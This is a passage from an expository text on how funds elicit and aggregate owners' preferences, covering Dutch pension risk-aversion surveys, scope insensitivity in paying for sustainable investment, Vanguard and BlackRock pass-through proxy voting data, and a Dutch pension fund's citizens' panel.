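Members seem to have accepted a small loss readily and rejected a large one. The board could conclude that there is a limit, but not where it is, since "a bit lower" might mean €5 a month to one member and €50 to another. Each row of the table also covers different people. Some members may expect the policy to cost a lot because they dislike it. If so, telling the others that the cost is high would reduce their support by less than the table suggests. *Investor Democracy* (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a later binding vote in which the fund put the cost to its members more directly.

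Exclusions were easier for members to decide. Upperman and colleagues report that 85.8 percent would exclude companies that use child labour, 79.4 percent makers of controversial weapons, 44.2 percent tobacco companies and 17.4 percent alcohol producers. A board can turn such answers into a list of banned assets, although members were again not shown what their choices would cost. Answers also depended on how the question was put. When asked in general terms whether the fund should exclude companies or talk to them, 58 percent accepted exclusion, but when members saw a list of reasons for excluding companies, only 5.7 percent chose to exclude nothing.

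### How Dutch law turns answers into a number

Dutch pension providers must calculate the rate at which their members would trade return against risk. The Netherlands is moving its workplace pensions to a system in which contributions are fixed and pensions rise and fall with investment results, so providers must decide how much risk each age group should bear. The law requires them to consult a survey of their members when they do, and the survey must yield the group's relative risk aversion, the γ in Merton's formula for the best equity share. AFM's *Leidraad risicopreferentieonderzoeken* (2023), guidance from the Dutch financial conduct regulator, explains what such a survey should look like.

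It should show members amounts they can compare with their present income: monthly pension after tax, in today's money and including the state pension. The odds should be moderate, such as 50/50, because people misjudge small probabilities. Suppose a member chooses between a steady pension, which pays either €1,900 or €2,100 a month with equal chances, and a riskier one, which pays either €1,600 or €2,600. The riskier one pays €100 more on average. Economists commonly describe the value of an income c as

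u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

With this formula, a person with a γ of about 1.7 finds the two pensions equally good. If the member chooses the steady one, her γ is higher. The survey might then offer her a milder risk of €1,700 or €2,500. If she accepts it, her γ is below about 2.9, and a few more choices narrow the range further. The AFM calls this a choice sequence. It also accepts other methods, such as a tool that lets members build the spread of outcomes they would like. It rejects surveys that only ask how willing people are to take risks in general, because nobody can derive γ from the answer.

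With this procedure, the member's answer doesn't depend on forecasts, as it would if she were asked for her preferred equity share. She judges the amounts on her screen, so her γ is the same whether or not those amounts are realistic. The fund uses forecasts only later, when it chooses investments.

Forecasts can still spoil the questions. AFM's *Haal waardevolle inzichten uit het RPO* (2024), a review of surveys by a number of providers, found some in which the riskier option offered a higher expected pension with hardly any extra risk, mostly over long investment periods. According to the 2023 guidance, the likely causes are high assumed returns on shares and the assumption that share prices recover after a fall. Almost anyone would choose such an option, so the answers reveal nothing about members' attitudes to risk. One provider in the 2024 review solved the problem by capping the share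 returns used to calculate the amounts it showed its youngest members. The AFM approves and considers a clean measurement of preferences more important than the most realistic amounts.

The same review found that every provider that ran its survey after 1 July 2023 had calculated γ. Nearly all now offered a wide enough range of choices. In the AFM's previous review, many members had ended up at the edge of the range, presumably because they wanted more or less risk than the survey allowed. Some providers still showed a bad, an expected and a good outcome without saying how likely each was. Most tried to identify members who had misunderstood the questions, for instance by repeating the first question at the end and excluding anyone who answered it differently, but they often did not specify in advance which answers they would drop.

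### What the board decides

A member's risk aversion, γ, applies to her whole retirement income, but the fund invests only part of it. The AFM therefore expects providers to count at least future earnings and the state pension, which do not depend on the stock market. Suppose γ is 3 and shares are expected to earn 3 percentage points more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 16 percent. Merton's rule then puts 39 percent of total wealth in shares. A 60-year-old with €200,000 in the fund, and a state pension and remaining earnings worth another €200,000, should hold €156,000 in shares, or 78 percent of her pension pot. A 40-year-old with €80,000 in the fund and €400,000 in future earnings and state pension should hold about €187,000, more than twice her pot. The fund's cap on risk therefore limits how much she holds in shares, and her survey answers hardly affect the amount.

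The next problem is that members of the same age disagree. According to Ortec Finance's *Van risicohouding naar beleid*, from a consultancy that advises pension funds, boards still have many choices to make after the survey, including how to deal with the spread of answers. Imagine five members of the same age whose γ is 1.5, 2, 3, 6 and 12. With the same forecasts, and leaving other income aside, the board could:

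- take the average γ of 4.9, which gives 24 percent in shares
- take the median member, which gives 39 percent
- work out each member's ideal share and average those, which gives 41 percent

All three are reasonable readings of the same answers. The median is the obvious winner on the spending and equity questions that Black's theorem covers, but the law does not require a board to use it or specify how much weight the survey gets. The provider must set the risk level using the survey, scientific findings and what it knows about its members, and pension funds must consult their other governing bodies when they assess the results.

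The board then records a risk level for each age group, using measures set by law. Once a fund starts using the answers to set age groups and risk measures, supervision passes from the AFM to the central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank. According to Kortleve's *Risicohouding voor een solidaire premieregeling* (2023), the fund tests its investment policy against the recorded levels every year, changes the policy if it fails, and repeats the survey every five years. A strict test could force a fund to change its policy merely because the economic scenarios used in the test had changed. Ortec Finance's *Slagen we voor de toets op de risicohouding* quotes guidance that a fund's policy should not systematically breach its limits because of outside factors, and reports that funds have given themselves a limited margin for this.

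The Dutch procedure produces limits that a manager can follow and a supervisor can check, but those limits are the board's interpretation of members' answers. The recorded limits alone would not show an AI manager whether they reflected the median member, the most cautious one or the board's own caution. Some providers also ask about sustainable investing in the same survey, but the law requires a number only for risk.

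### Paying the same for more

Using a trade-off rate means assuming that people will pay more for more of what they value. Surveys on public goods have cast doubt on this for decades. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked American households what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil ponds. The average answers were about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

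Investors may behave in a similar way. Engler, Gutsche and Smeets cite several studies in which many investors accept higher fees for sustainable investments. Florian Heeb and colleagues (2023) ran a field experiment to test whether the amount investors would pay depends on how much good the investment does. Investors would pay a substantial amount for a sustainable investment but not significantly more for one with a larger impact. The same was true of people who specialise in impact investing. Participants who compared several sustainable investments did care which had more impact, but not how much each achieved in absolute terms. The researchers concluded that people were mainly paying for the good feeling of choosing a sustainable investment.

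Suppose owners say they would give up 200 kroner a year for a portfolio that avoids one tonne of emissions, and the same amount for one that avoids ten tonnes. The first answer implies a rate of 200 kroner per tonne and the second a rate of 20. A manager who uses 200 will pay up to 2,000 kroner to avoid ten tonnes, which is ten times what the owners offered. A manager who uses 20 will turn down the one-tonne portfolio if it costs 200 kroner, even though the owners said they would pay that. A manager who follows the answers literally should look for the cheapest investment that owners will accept as sustainable, however little it achieves, but hardly any owner would endorse that as an explicit instruction.

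In an auction experiment by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), participants bid for shares in companies that helped or harmed charities by different amounts. Their bids rose and fell in proportion to the amount, perhaps because the amounts were in money and easy to compare with the price. But they bid no more when the charity would receive the money only if they bought the share. They wanted to own a good company and didn't seem to care whether owning it changed anything.

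Heeb's experiment suggests that the trade-off rate depends on the amount in the question. Bonnefon's suggests that researchers may get a stable rate, but for emissions by the companies an owner holds rather than emissions the fund prevents. A fund that sells its coal shares to another investor immediately reduces the emissions of the companies it holds, but may not prevent any emissions. Owners who object to owning coal shares would pay for the sale, while owners who want less coal burned might prefer the fund to keep the shares and vote them. A survey therefore has to establish which of the two people want, as well as how much they would pay.

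Better information may help. Bauer, Cooper and colleagues note that Heeb and his co-authors suspected that limited knowledge explained people's weak response to impact. If so, people who have had time to learn what an investment achieves should give answers that better reflect the size of its impact. Even a survey of a few minutes can test for the problem by asking different groups about different amounts of impact, and a fund should not use a rate that fails this test.

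### Asking citizens about a public fund

Opinion polls ask whole populations to weigh money against other aims, but usually without stating the amounts involved. Bauer and colleagues quote the World Values Survey, in which 45.2 percent of the Dutch and 38.2 percent of Americans said that protecting the environment should come first even if the economy grows more slowly. A fund's manager could make little use of these answers, because the question leaves out how much growth would slow and how much protection would result.

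A survey of Norwegians about their fund could borrow from the Dutch method, but it would be hard to find amounts that mean something to respondents. A Dutch member can compare a monthly pension with her salary, whereas a citizen-owner receives nothing directly from the fund. Giving up 0.1 percentage points of return would cost the Norwegian fund about NOK 21 billion a year at its value at the end of 2025, or about NOK 3,800 per inhabitant. That money would otherwise pay for hospitals, roads or tax cuts, so a citizen who thinks the state wastes money may give it up more easily than one who depends on public care, even if they care equally about the climate.

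Questions about risk would run into the same problem. The fund pays for about 27 percent of the central government budget, so if it lost a fifth of its value and the state cut withdrawals in proportion, the budget would shrink by about 5 percent. Researchers could ask people to choose between a steady budget and one that is larger on average but might shrink that much. Each person's γ would then reflect both how much she dislikes risk and how she thinks the government would spread the cuts. Dutch providers handle a milder version of this problem by adding the state pension to the amounts they show. In Norway, researchers would have to tell people which services would shrink, and whoever wrote that description would influence the answers.

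## Records of pass-through voting

The board of the Dutch pension fund put its question to members once. Investors in many American index funds can now answer a similar question whenever they like, and their answers affect how the funds' shares are voted. In January 2022, BlackRock began letting institutional clients direct the votes attached to their portion of some pooled funds. Vanguard and State Street, its main rivals in index funds, opened programmes to individual investors in 2023.

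*The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces these programmes to political pressure. The three firms hold about 20 percent of the American share market. Some critics said they supervised companies too little, and others said they used other people's money to push climate and social causes. In 2021 Texas barred its public bodies from doing business with managers that boycott oil and gas companies. By 2022 all three firms had announced that they would hand some votes back to investors. Brav and colleagues warn that a manager in this position may be satisfied with any programme that keeps regulators away, even one that captures investors' views poorly.

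### How a choice becomes a vote

The fund owns the shares and casts the votes, but Vanguard explains that an investor can choose one of five voting policies, which are written sets of rules for how to vote. She does this through her Vanguard account, or on a separate website if she holds the fund through another broker. Vanguard works out her proportionate part of the fund's shares in each company and votes that part under her policy. Her choice stays in force until she changes it and extends to other funds she holds as they join the programme. If she makes no choice, the fund votes her part under its own policy.

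Suppose a fund owns 1,000,000 shares in a company that is asking shareholders to approve its chief executive's pay. Investors with 3 percent of the fund have chosen voting policies for their 30,000 shares. Policies that support the pay package cover 59 percent of those shares and policies that oppose it cover 41 percent, a split that could easily have resulted from the choices investors made in 2025. If the fund's manager votes the remaining shares for the package, the fund casts 987,700 votes for it and 12,300 against.

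The fund does not need a rule for combining its investors' answers, because it can cast some votes for a proposal and others against it. The company counts all the shares and the majority wins. This works for votes but not for most of the other decisions a fund's objective covers. A fund cannot hold 70 percent in shares for one owner and 40 percent for another unless it keeps a separate account for each.

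### Three menus

Most of the available policies come from proxy advisers, firms that sell recommendations on how to vote at shareholder meetings. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, and Egan-Jones is smaller.

| | BlackRock | State Street | Vanguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Institutions in many pooled funds and separate accounts; individuals in a US programme | Institutions and individuals, with 81 percent of its index share assets | Individuals, financial advisers, retirement plans and state education savings plans in 32 funds |
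| Eligible assets | $3.96 trillion | $1.9 trillion | Nearly $4 trillion |
| Menu besides the manager's own policy | 16 advisers' policies for institutions, 7 for individuals | The company board's recommendations and 10 outside policies | The board's recommendations, an Egan-Jones policy, a Glass Lewis policy, and copying other shareholders |
| If the investor does nothing | BlackRock votes | State Street votes | The fund votes under its own policy |

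The longer menus include policies for Catholic investors, trade-union pension funds and public pension funds. Large BlackRock clients can also write their own policy, and those with separate accounts can override it at particular companies. Outside the United States, Vanguard has so far limited its programme to professional investors, first in Britain and, from 2027, in Ireland, according to Investment International's *Vanguard adds Ireland-domiciled funds to shareholder voting programme*.

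BlackRock reports that clients with $923 billion, or 23 percent of the eligible assets, had chosen to use its programme as of 30 June 2026. This includes both institutions and individuals, and Brav and colleagues attribute the high take-up to the large number of institutions among BlackRock's clients. A pension fund with $10 billion has staff to read voting policies and trustees who must account for their decisions. Its choice reflects what the trustees want, which may differ from what the pensioners want. Vanguard's record is more relevant to citizen-owners because most of its clients are individuals.

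### Two in a hundred

Vanguard has expanded its pass-through voting programme every year, and the number of people using it has grown enormously, but the share of eligible people who use it has barely changed.

| Year | Funds | Eligible investors | Investors who chose a policy | Share of those eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 400,000 | 6,800 | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 million | 40,000 | 2.0% |
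| 2025 | 8 | 4 million | 82,000 | 2.1% |
| 2026 | 32 | 22 million | More than 500,000 | About 2.3% |

The figures up to 2025 come from Vanguard's (2025) report on participation and preferences. In September 2026, Vanguard (2026) announced that participation had grown "more than sixfold" within a year. The number of eligible investors had grown more than fivefold since the 2025 voting season, mainly because the programme now included the firm's $1.5 trillion flagship fund.

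Some of the growth may not reflect individual decisions. The head of the programme said in an interview (Vanguard, 2026) that participation was rising particularly among retirement plan sponsors (usually employers) and state education savings plans. A sponsor can pass the choice on to the people in its plan or make it for them. Vanguard (2025) reported that sponsors representing more than 100,000 people had joined that year.

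Measured in money, take-up in 2025 was slightly higher. By Vanguard's count, investors with nearly $9 billion of the $264 billion eligible had made a choice, or 3.4 percent. Brav and colleagues reached 2.8 percent by a different route. They knew from the funds' public filings what part of each fund's shares Vanguard had voted under its own policy (s), and from Vanguard what part of the choosers' money had picked that same policy (q). If p is the part of the fund whose investors made any choice, then

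s = pq + (1 − p), so p = (1 − s) / (1 − q)

With s at 98.16 percent and q at 35 percent, p is 2.8 percent, and it ranged from 1.1 to 5.1 percent across the eight funds. Their figure is probably lower because it reflects the choices in force when companies drew up their lists of voters, and people kept making choices after that.

Apathy is only part of the reason for low participation. Investors who held the funds directly with Vanguard, and could choose inside the account they already used, committed 9 percent of their money in 2025. Take-up was about 1.5 percent for the remaining assets, which were mostly with other brokers. Many of those investors had to respond to an email or postcard and visit an unfamiliar website. Direct clients may also be more interested in voting, but the size of the gap suggests that convenience matters a good deal. Even so, 57 percent of investors in a Vanguard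 survey said they were interested in taking part, several times the take-up among direct clients.

### What the choosers picked

Vanguard reports the choices as shares of the participating money, not of the people taking part.

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard's own | 36% | 43% | 35% |
| Company board's recommendations | 17% | 30% | 24% |
| Glass Lewis ESG (environmental, social and governance) | 45% | 24% | 18% |
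| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | – | – | 23% |
| Copying other shareholders | – | – | 0.5% |
| Not voting | 2% | 2% | – |

The fall in support for the ESG policy may partly reflect a change in the programme's mix of funds rather than in investors' views. One of the three funds in 2023 was an ESG fund, which excludes companies on environmental and social grounds, and Vanguard later added much larger conventional funds. In 2025, investors in the ESG fund who chose a voting policy still assigned 80 percent of their money to the ESG policy, compared with 11 to 16 percent in the other seven funds. The ESG fund held 4 percent of the eligible assets but accounted for nearly a third of the money assigned to the policy.

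Weighting choices by money also gives wealthy clients most of the influence. Direct clients with less than $100,000 at Vanguard chose the ESG policy for 40 percent of their money and Egan-Jones for 8 percent. Among those with more than $5 million, the figures were 13 and 30 percent. Although the ESG policy led in every group below $5 million, Egan-Jones led overall, by 24 percent to 18. Women favoured the ESG policy by two to one and men favoured Egan-Jones, but the totals imply that women held only about a sixth of the money. Clients under 45 chose the ESG policy for 42 percent of their money, but their choices barely affected the total.

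In a public fund, where every owner has an equal share, the result could be quite different from Vanguard's, even if the owners wanted the same things as Vanguard investors of the same age, sex and wealth.

The ESG fund also gives some evidence of whether funds vote as their investors would like. In the spring of 2025, Vanguard's own policy supported 11 percent of shareholder proposals at the companies in that fund, while the ESG policy would have supported 62 percent. Most of the investors who chose a policy wanted votes very different from those the fund cast for investors who made no choice. But those who chose held only about 5 percent of the fund's money. The holders of the other 95 percent may have included many who would have made the same choice and many who bought the fund for its list of companies and had never thought about its votes.

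### What each policy contains

Brav and colleagues matched Vanguard's voting records for July 2024 to June 2025 with the text of every proposal. They then counted how often each policy called for a vote different from Vanguard's.

| Type of vote | Number | Board's recommendations | Egan-Jones | Glass Lewis ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election of directors | 9,134 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 23.9% |
| Executive pay | 1,181 | 1.6% | 25.7% | 49.4% |
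| Choice of auditor | 1,245 | 0% | 0.3% | 43.9% |
| Shareholder proposals on the environment | 49 | 0% | 0% | 65.3% |
| Shareholder proposals on social issues | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 48.0% |
| Shareholder proposals on governance | 157 | 19.1% | 50.3% | 58.6% |
| All votes, including other types | 12,769 | 1.1% | 4.7% | 28.3% |

On the environment, three of the four policies sided with the board every time, and the fourth departed from it on about two thirds of the climate proposals. No policy suited an investor who wanted her fund to back only the best-argued third of those proposals.

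Choosing the ESG policy would also have changed many of her votes on other matters. The policy differed from Vanguard's on about 3,600 votes, of which only some 80 concerned environmental or social proposals. Some of the other differences had an environmental or social motive, since the guidelines tell Glass Lewis to hold it against directors if fewer than a third of their board's members are women, or if certain companies lack a net-zero target. But the policy also opposes any auditor who has served a company for 20 years or more, a rule an investor could find only by reading deep into the guidelines.

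The label on the Egan-Jones policy is no easier to interpret. The policy is described as putting shareholder value first and rejecting environmental and social proposals unless they contribute directly to the company's revenue. It opposed about a quarter of executive pay packages and supported many proposals to give shareholders more power, though investors might expect it to side with company boards. Using 863 pay votes, Brav and colleagues found that Egan-Jones was 11 percentage points more likely to oppose packages with above-median excess pay, a standard estimate of how much a chief executive earns beyond what the company's size, industry and results would predict. These votes are defensible, but probably not what every investor who chose "wealth-focused" had in mind.

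The written policy also does not settle every vote. Glass Lewis's ESG policy and its standard policy led to different recommendations on 1,014 director elections. Brav and colleagues found a reason in the ESG guidelines for the different recommendation in 664 of these elections, but not in the other 350.

### If every Vanguard investor chose

These choices currently have almost no effect on the results of shareholder votes. In June 2025, eBay's shareholders voted on a proposal to make it easier to call a special meeting. Vanguard held 57.3 million shares and voted nearly all of them against it. Investors who made a choice in the pilot funds accounted for 27,391 votes in favour. The proposal failed with 49.0 percent support.

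Brav and colleagues asked what would have happened if all the investors in Vanguard's funds had chosen a voting policy, in the same proportions as those who did so in 2025. The Egan-Jones and ESG policies both supported the eBay proposal, so 41 percent of Vanguard's shares would have switched to supporting it, and it would have passed with 55.2 percent. Of the 132 votes in the 2025 season that ended with between 40 and 60 percent support, 14 would have had a different result. Six failed shareholder proposals and two failed management proposals would have passed, and six successful management proposals, most of them on executive pay, would have failed.

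The same exercise for 2024 produced the opposite effect. At Tesla, two shareholder proposals, one for simple majority voting and the other for yearly election of the whole board, had narrowly passed with Vanguard's support and against management's wishes. Under full participation both would have failed, with 49.6 and 49.9 percent of the vote, because many investors who chose a voting policy had picked the one that follows the company board. Brav and colleagues conclude that voting choice helps activists when the fund manager opposes them and hurts them when the fund manager supports them.

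The Tesla result is fragile. It assumes that 36 percent of the choosers' shares would have backed management or gone unvoted, but Vanguard's rounded figures for 2024 total 32 percent. With 32 percent, the first proposal gets almost exactly 50 percent and the second still passes, with 50.2 percent. Its larger assumption is that the 97 percent who made no choice would choose like the 3 percent who did. Brav and colleagues themselves expect those who opt in to hold more extreme views than the typical investor. Their exercise is best read as a measure of how much a large manager's single block of votes matters in close contests.

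### When choice helps investors and when it hurts them

If more people did choose, investors as a group might not be better off. *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2023) compares three arrangements: the manager casts all the votes, every investor has to vote, or each investor decides whether to delegate. In the model, a proposal has a common value, such as its effect on profit, which is uncertain but which the manager has some information about. It also has a private value that differs between investors, for instance because they feel differently about the climate.

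When investors want the same thing, it is best to let them choose whether to delegate their votes. Those who know little leave their votes with the manager, and those who know something useful cast their own. Compulsory voting would add many uninformed votes. Malenko and Malenko point out that this informational benefit gets little attention, while much of the public debate concerns investors' values.

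When investors want different things, a choice that suits each of them can hurt them as a group. For example, five investors might hold equal shares of a fund that owns a whole company. A proposal will either earn each of them 10 or lose each of them 10, with equal probability, and only the manager knows which. Each investor also attaches a private value b to seeing it pass. If the manager decides, the proposal passes only when it is profitable, and an investor gets ½(10 + b) on average. If it always passes she gets b on average, and if it never passes she gets nothing. She is therefore better off leaving the decision to the manager when b is between −10 and 10. Above that range she wants the proposal always to pass, and below it she wants it never to pass.

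Suppose two investors have a b of 12, two have a b of −12, and the fifth has a b of 0. The first four keep their votes and cancel one another out. The fifth delegates, so the manager's informed vote decides, and the group's expected gain is 25. If the fifth investor's b is also 12, she keeps her vote, and the proposal passes three to two whether or not it is profitable. The group's expected gain is then 12, compared with 31 if the manager cast every vote. Voting herself instead of delegating raises her own expected gain by 1 and lowers the other four's combined expected gain by 20.

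Strong feelings can also justify the loss. If the three supporters valued the proposal at 30 each, the group would gain 66 if its members voted themselves and 58 if they left the vote to the manager. The effect of polarisation therefore depends on whose views harden. If only people at the extremes harden their views, the moderates go on delegating and the manager's information still influences the result. If the moderates take sides too, the fund can lose more in information than it gains in representation. Too many people may also delegate, because someone who hands her vote to the manager ignores the harm to investors who strongly oppose the manager's position. When enough people hold very strong views, even compulsory voting can be the best of the three arrangements.

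Because information costs money, a manager who casts fewer votes has less reason to study companies. Investors then have less reason to delegate their votes, so the manager casts even fewer. In the model, this cycle can leave nobody informed, even if all investors share the same goal.

Vanguard's funds are far from that point, since the manager still votes about 98 percent of the shares under its own policy. The funds' record doesn't show that the remaining investors delegated on purpose, which the model assumes, and some of them presumably never opened the email.

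In an extension of their model, Malenko and Malenko show that a fund manager may offer voting choice to keep dissatisfied investors from leaving, even when it is against investors' collective interest. This does not apply to a public fund, because citizen-owners cannot take their money elsewhere. The state could therefore decide on the merits whether to offer voting choice. Citizens would still lack information, since few know anything useful about the board of a foreign chemicals company.

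### Apathy, defaults and the people who write the menu

Vanguard's funds face about 170,000 votes a year at 13,000 companies. No investor could study them all, and each has too small a stake to make it worthwhile. A menu replaces these thousands of decisions with one, but investors still have to understand what they are choosing, and Brav and colleagues doubt that many will read the guidelines. They see the same problem with the main alternatives. Jill Fisch and Jeff Schwartz have proposed that managers survey investors and vote accordingly, which would at least reveal views on separate issues. But people will only finish a short survey, and somebody would still have to judge whether a given pay package is excessive. Caleb Griffin would let investors hand their votes to any organisation they trust, such as Greenpeace, much as voters rely on a party. People would learn more from the organisation's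 name than from a page of rules. Brav and colleagues reply that few charities could prepare positions on every vote, and that rich activists or internet celebrities might step in instead.

Because so many investors make no choice, the default matters far more than the choices. All three firms vote these investors' shares themselves. Regulators have suggested voting the shares in proportion to the choices other investors make. At Vanguard in 2025, this would have let investors with 3 percent of the money decide the votes for all of it. Brav and colleagues prefer to leave the votes with the manager, who has the size and staff to follow companies, as long as opting out is easy. Copying other shareholders' votes or not voting would at least avoid giving power to proxy advisers.

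The case for letting the manager vote by default is weaker in a public fund. If 2 percent of Norwegians took part in such a scheme, about 112,000 people would choose, and what the ministry did with everyone else's votes would determine nearly every result. That decision is part of the fund's objective, and someone accountable to the other 98 percent should make it.

Managers and proxy advisers mostly control which voting policies investors can choose. BlackRock offers its individual American investors a climate policy, while Vanguard's investors must take climate, auditors and board seats in one package. Vanguard says it picked policies with clear guidelines and a record of following them. One argument for short menus is that people who face too many options often choose nothing. To avoid this, Brav and colleagues suggest letting investors pick a policy for environmental and social proposals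 alone and leaving the rest to the manager. Those proposals made up 1.2 percent of the votes in their 2025 data, so the manager would keep nearly all its influence, and the investor would have much less to read.

How well a few policies can represent investors depends on how their views vary. Robert Jackson and Jonathon Zytnick studied the votes of individual investors and found that they rarely change their outlook from one proposal to the next. One common factor, their attitude to management, explained 56 percent of the variation, and the next explained 14.4 percent. Brav and colleagues take this as evidence that a handful of policies cannot capture investors' preferences. The finding could equally support a short menu. If over half the variation lies along a single line from trust to distrust of management, four or five policies spaced along that line would suit many people reasonably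 well. Vanguard's policies are badly spaced, with three close together at the trusting end and the fourth far from them.

The schemes also give more power to proxy advisers, who have weaker reasons than managers to use it well. A manager typically pays an adviser a flat fee, regardless of how many investors pick its policy or how the policy performs. Some advisers also sell services to the companies they advise on. They have reputations to protect, though, and a good policy may attract other managers. Brav and colleagues would tie part of the fee to the amount of money held by investors who choose a policy, and would have regulators require more disclosure. They concede that higher fees could leave managers with less to spend on their own research.

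### What American rules require

No federal rule requires a fund to pass votes through to its investors. The INDEX Act, a bill that Republican senators introduced in 2022 and that returned to Congress in 2025, would change this for passively managed funds. Under the 2022 text, a fund that owned more than 1 percent of a company would need instructions from its investors to vote on anything but routine matters. If investors took part at the rate they now do at Vanguard, about 97 percent of the fund's votes on contested questions would go uncast, and hedge funds, company founders and other shareholders would decide those questions.

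The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, has been more permissive. In supplementary guidance, the SEC (2026) reminds investment advisers that they need not take on the job of voting for a client. Adviser and client may agree to pass votes through, copy other shareholders, abstain or not vote, which is the cheapest option. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said it was time to "break with the status quo" of voting every share.

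Another change affects which questions reach investors. A company may leave some shareholder proposals off the ballot, and it used to ask the SEC's staff for assurance before doing so. In November 2025 the SEC stepped back from giving it. Companies then filed 48.5 percent fewer notices of exclusion, according to Glass Lewis' *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (2026), although many people had expected them to drop proposals freely. They were apparently reluctant to act without the SEC's backing. Shareholders filed as much as 47 percent fewer proposals, but the number that came to a vote fell by only about 12.4 percent. Glass Lewis sells advice on these votes, so it has an interest in their survival, but its count should be easy to check. Investors in a pass-through scheme can vote only on proposals that other people have filed and companies have let through.

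### What a policy choice reveals

An investor who picks the ESG policy has told her fund something, but not her trade-off rate. Suppose she expects the policy to cost her ΔR in return and to achieve an amount ΔG of whatever she values, and that she would give up λ of return for one unit of it. She prefers the ESG policy to Vanguard's if

λΔG > ΔR

so her choice shows only that λ is greater than ΔR/ΔG. The fund knows neither of these amounts, because the menu states no cost and no effect, and her own guesses stay in her head. Two investors can tick the same box when one would give up a tenth of her return to cut emissions and the other a thousandth.

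Many people who choose a voting policy may not expect to give up anything. Vanguard's page describes the Glass Lewis policy as resting on the belief that better disclosure on environmental and social matters could reduce risks and create opportunities for companies. Someone who shares that belief and cares only about money should choose the policy, so a person who chooses it could have a λ of zero. Like answers to questions about the equity share or the yearly payout, the choice mixes what people value with what they think will make money. The Egan-Jones policy comes closer to an explicit rate, since its rule against environmental proposals that do not add to revenue amounts to a λ of zero for the environment. But Vanguard's own policy produced the same votes on those proposals, so choosing one over the other gives no information about a person's λ for the environment.

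A manager can at least carry out a policy choice without first translating it into a number. An AI manager could do this for two of Vanguard's five options, which follow the board or copy the other shareholders' votes. The other three need judgement. For example, a system that had only the text of the ESG guidelines would have found no reason there for 350 of the votes against directors that Glass Lewis recommended under them.

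A menu could reveal more if its options differed only in how much they might cost the company. A fund might offer three climate policies that are identical except that the first supports only proposals that cost the company nothing, the second supports those that cost up to 1 percent of its yearly profit, and the third supports those that cost up to 5 percent. An investor who chose the second would have placed her limit between two amounts, much as a Dutch pension member does when she chooses between two incomes. Somebody would still have to estimate what each proposal costs, and many proposals, such as a request for a report on emissions, have small costs and unknown benefits.

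## A Dutch pension fund's panel and binding vote

People who tick a box in a short survey or pick a voting policy from a menu may know little about what they are choosing, and might want something else if they had the relevant information and time to think. Researchers call what a person would want under those conditions her considered preference, a notion that Bauer and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls. In *Investor Democracy* they describe how Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, the Dutch pension fund for retail workers whose members had voted on its sustainability goals in 2018, tried to discover its members' considered preferences and invest accordingly.

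In 2024 a citizens' panel of members drawn by lot spent three days learning about sustainable investing and wrote recommendations for the board. In 2025 the board put one of them to a binding vote of all members. Cooper and Bauer had set out the reasons for the panel's design in *How to Democratise Pension Funds?* (2024), published by Netspar.

By then the fund held about €30 billion for nearly 1.3 million people. In focus groups before the panel, some members did not seem to know that the fund invested their contributions.

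### How the fund drew its panel

The fund wrote to 20,000 randomly chosen members. It offered €360 for the three days, paid for travel and childcare, and required no prior knowledge. Only 154 people volunteered. From these, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that has helped recruit more than 40 such panels, selected 53 by lot. On the first day 49 came, and 43 completed the survey on the last day. The fund blamed a flu epidemic for the drop in numbers.

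A simple draw would have produced a panel as lopsided as the pool of volunteers. The foundation therefore set quotas for age, income, ethnicity, region, gender, and whether people put the environment or economic growth first. Quotas give some volunteers better odds than others. If eight women and two men volunteer for a panel of two women and two men, both men are certain of a place and each woman has one chance in four. With six quotas, a careless method can leave some volunteers with almost no chance. The foundation uses an algorithm that Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published in 2021. It searches for panels that meet every quota, assigns each panel a probability so that the lowest odds any volunteer faces are as high as possible, and then draws one panel using those probabilities.

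Quotas cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. Only 0.8 percent of invited members volunteered, and the letter said the fund wanted their views on sustainable investing, so the panel may have attracted people who already cared about the subject. Bauer and colleagues reply that the panel resembled the membership on nearly everything they could check, although panelists earned about €379 a month less.

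Other figures suggest that the panel nevertheless leaned towards sustainability. Before the first session, 55.8 percent of its members said they would accept a lower pension for sustainable investing. Only 30.3 percent of voters said so in 2025, in answer to a very similar question about impact investing. The voters were much older on average, which may explain part of the gap. The panel's quota for people who put the environment before the economy may also have been too high. It was based on a benchmark of 61.8 percent of the Dutch, while the article on the 2018 vote gave 45.2 percent, from the World Values Survey, though opinion may have shifted between the two measurements.

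### Three days in Utrecht

On the first day, panel members heard how Dutch pensions work, what forms sustainable investing takes and what it may cost. Each member then distributed 25 points among 14 topics. Investments in oil and gas companies received by far the most points, and the researchers invited speakers on the seven most popular topics. On the second day, each member attended four 20-minute sessions. On the third, small groups drafted recommendations and everyone voted on them in private. Professional moderators from outside the fund ran the discussions.

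Specialists in sustainable investing tend to believe in it, so the choice of speakers could have biased the result. Four outside academics helped choose them. After the last session, the researchers asked panel members how positive the experts and the other members had been about sustainable investing, and the average ratings differed by only 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. This is weak evidence against bias, because the ratings would also have been close if the experts had persuaded everyone over the three days.

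Bauer and colleagues' published excerpts from the sessions are better evidence, and they are mixed. One speaker warned that a fund that cuts emissions much faster than the market could lose a lot of money. The speaker on impact investing conceded that it costs somewhat more. When a student asked whether it might mean a lower pension, the speaker answered that the difference was probably limited for young members, who had decades until retirement. But if the return stays lower, young members lose most, because the loss compounds for longer. None of the 14 topics was specifically about financial return or risk, and at the end of the second day a participant remarked that the panel had heard little about how to assess risks.

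### What three days changed

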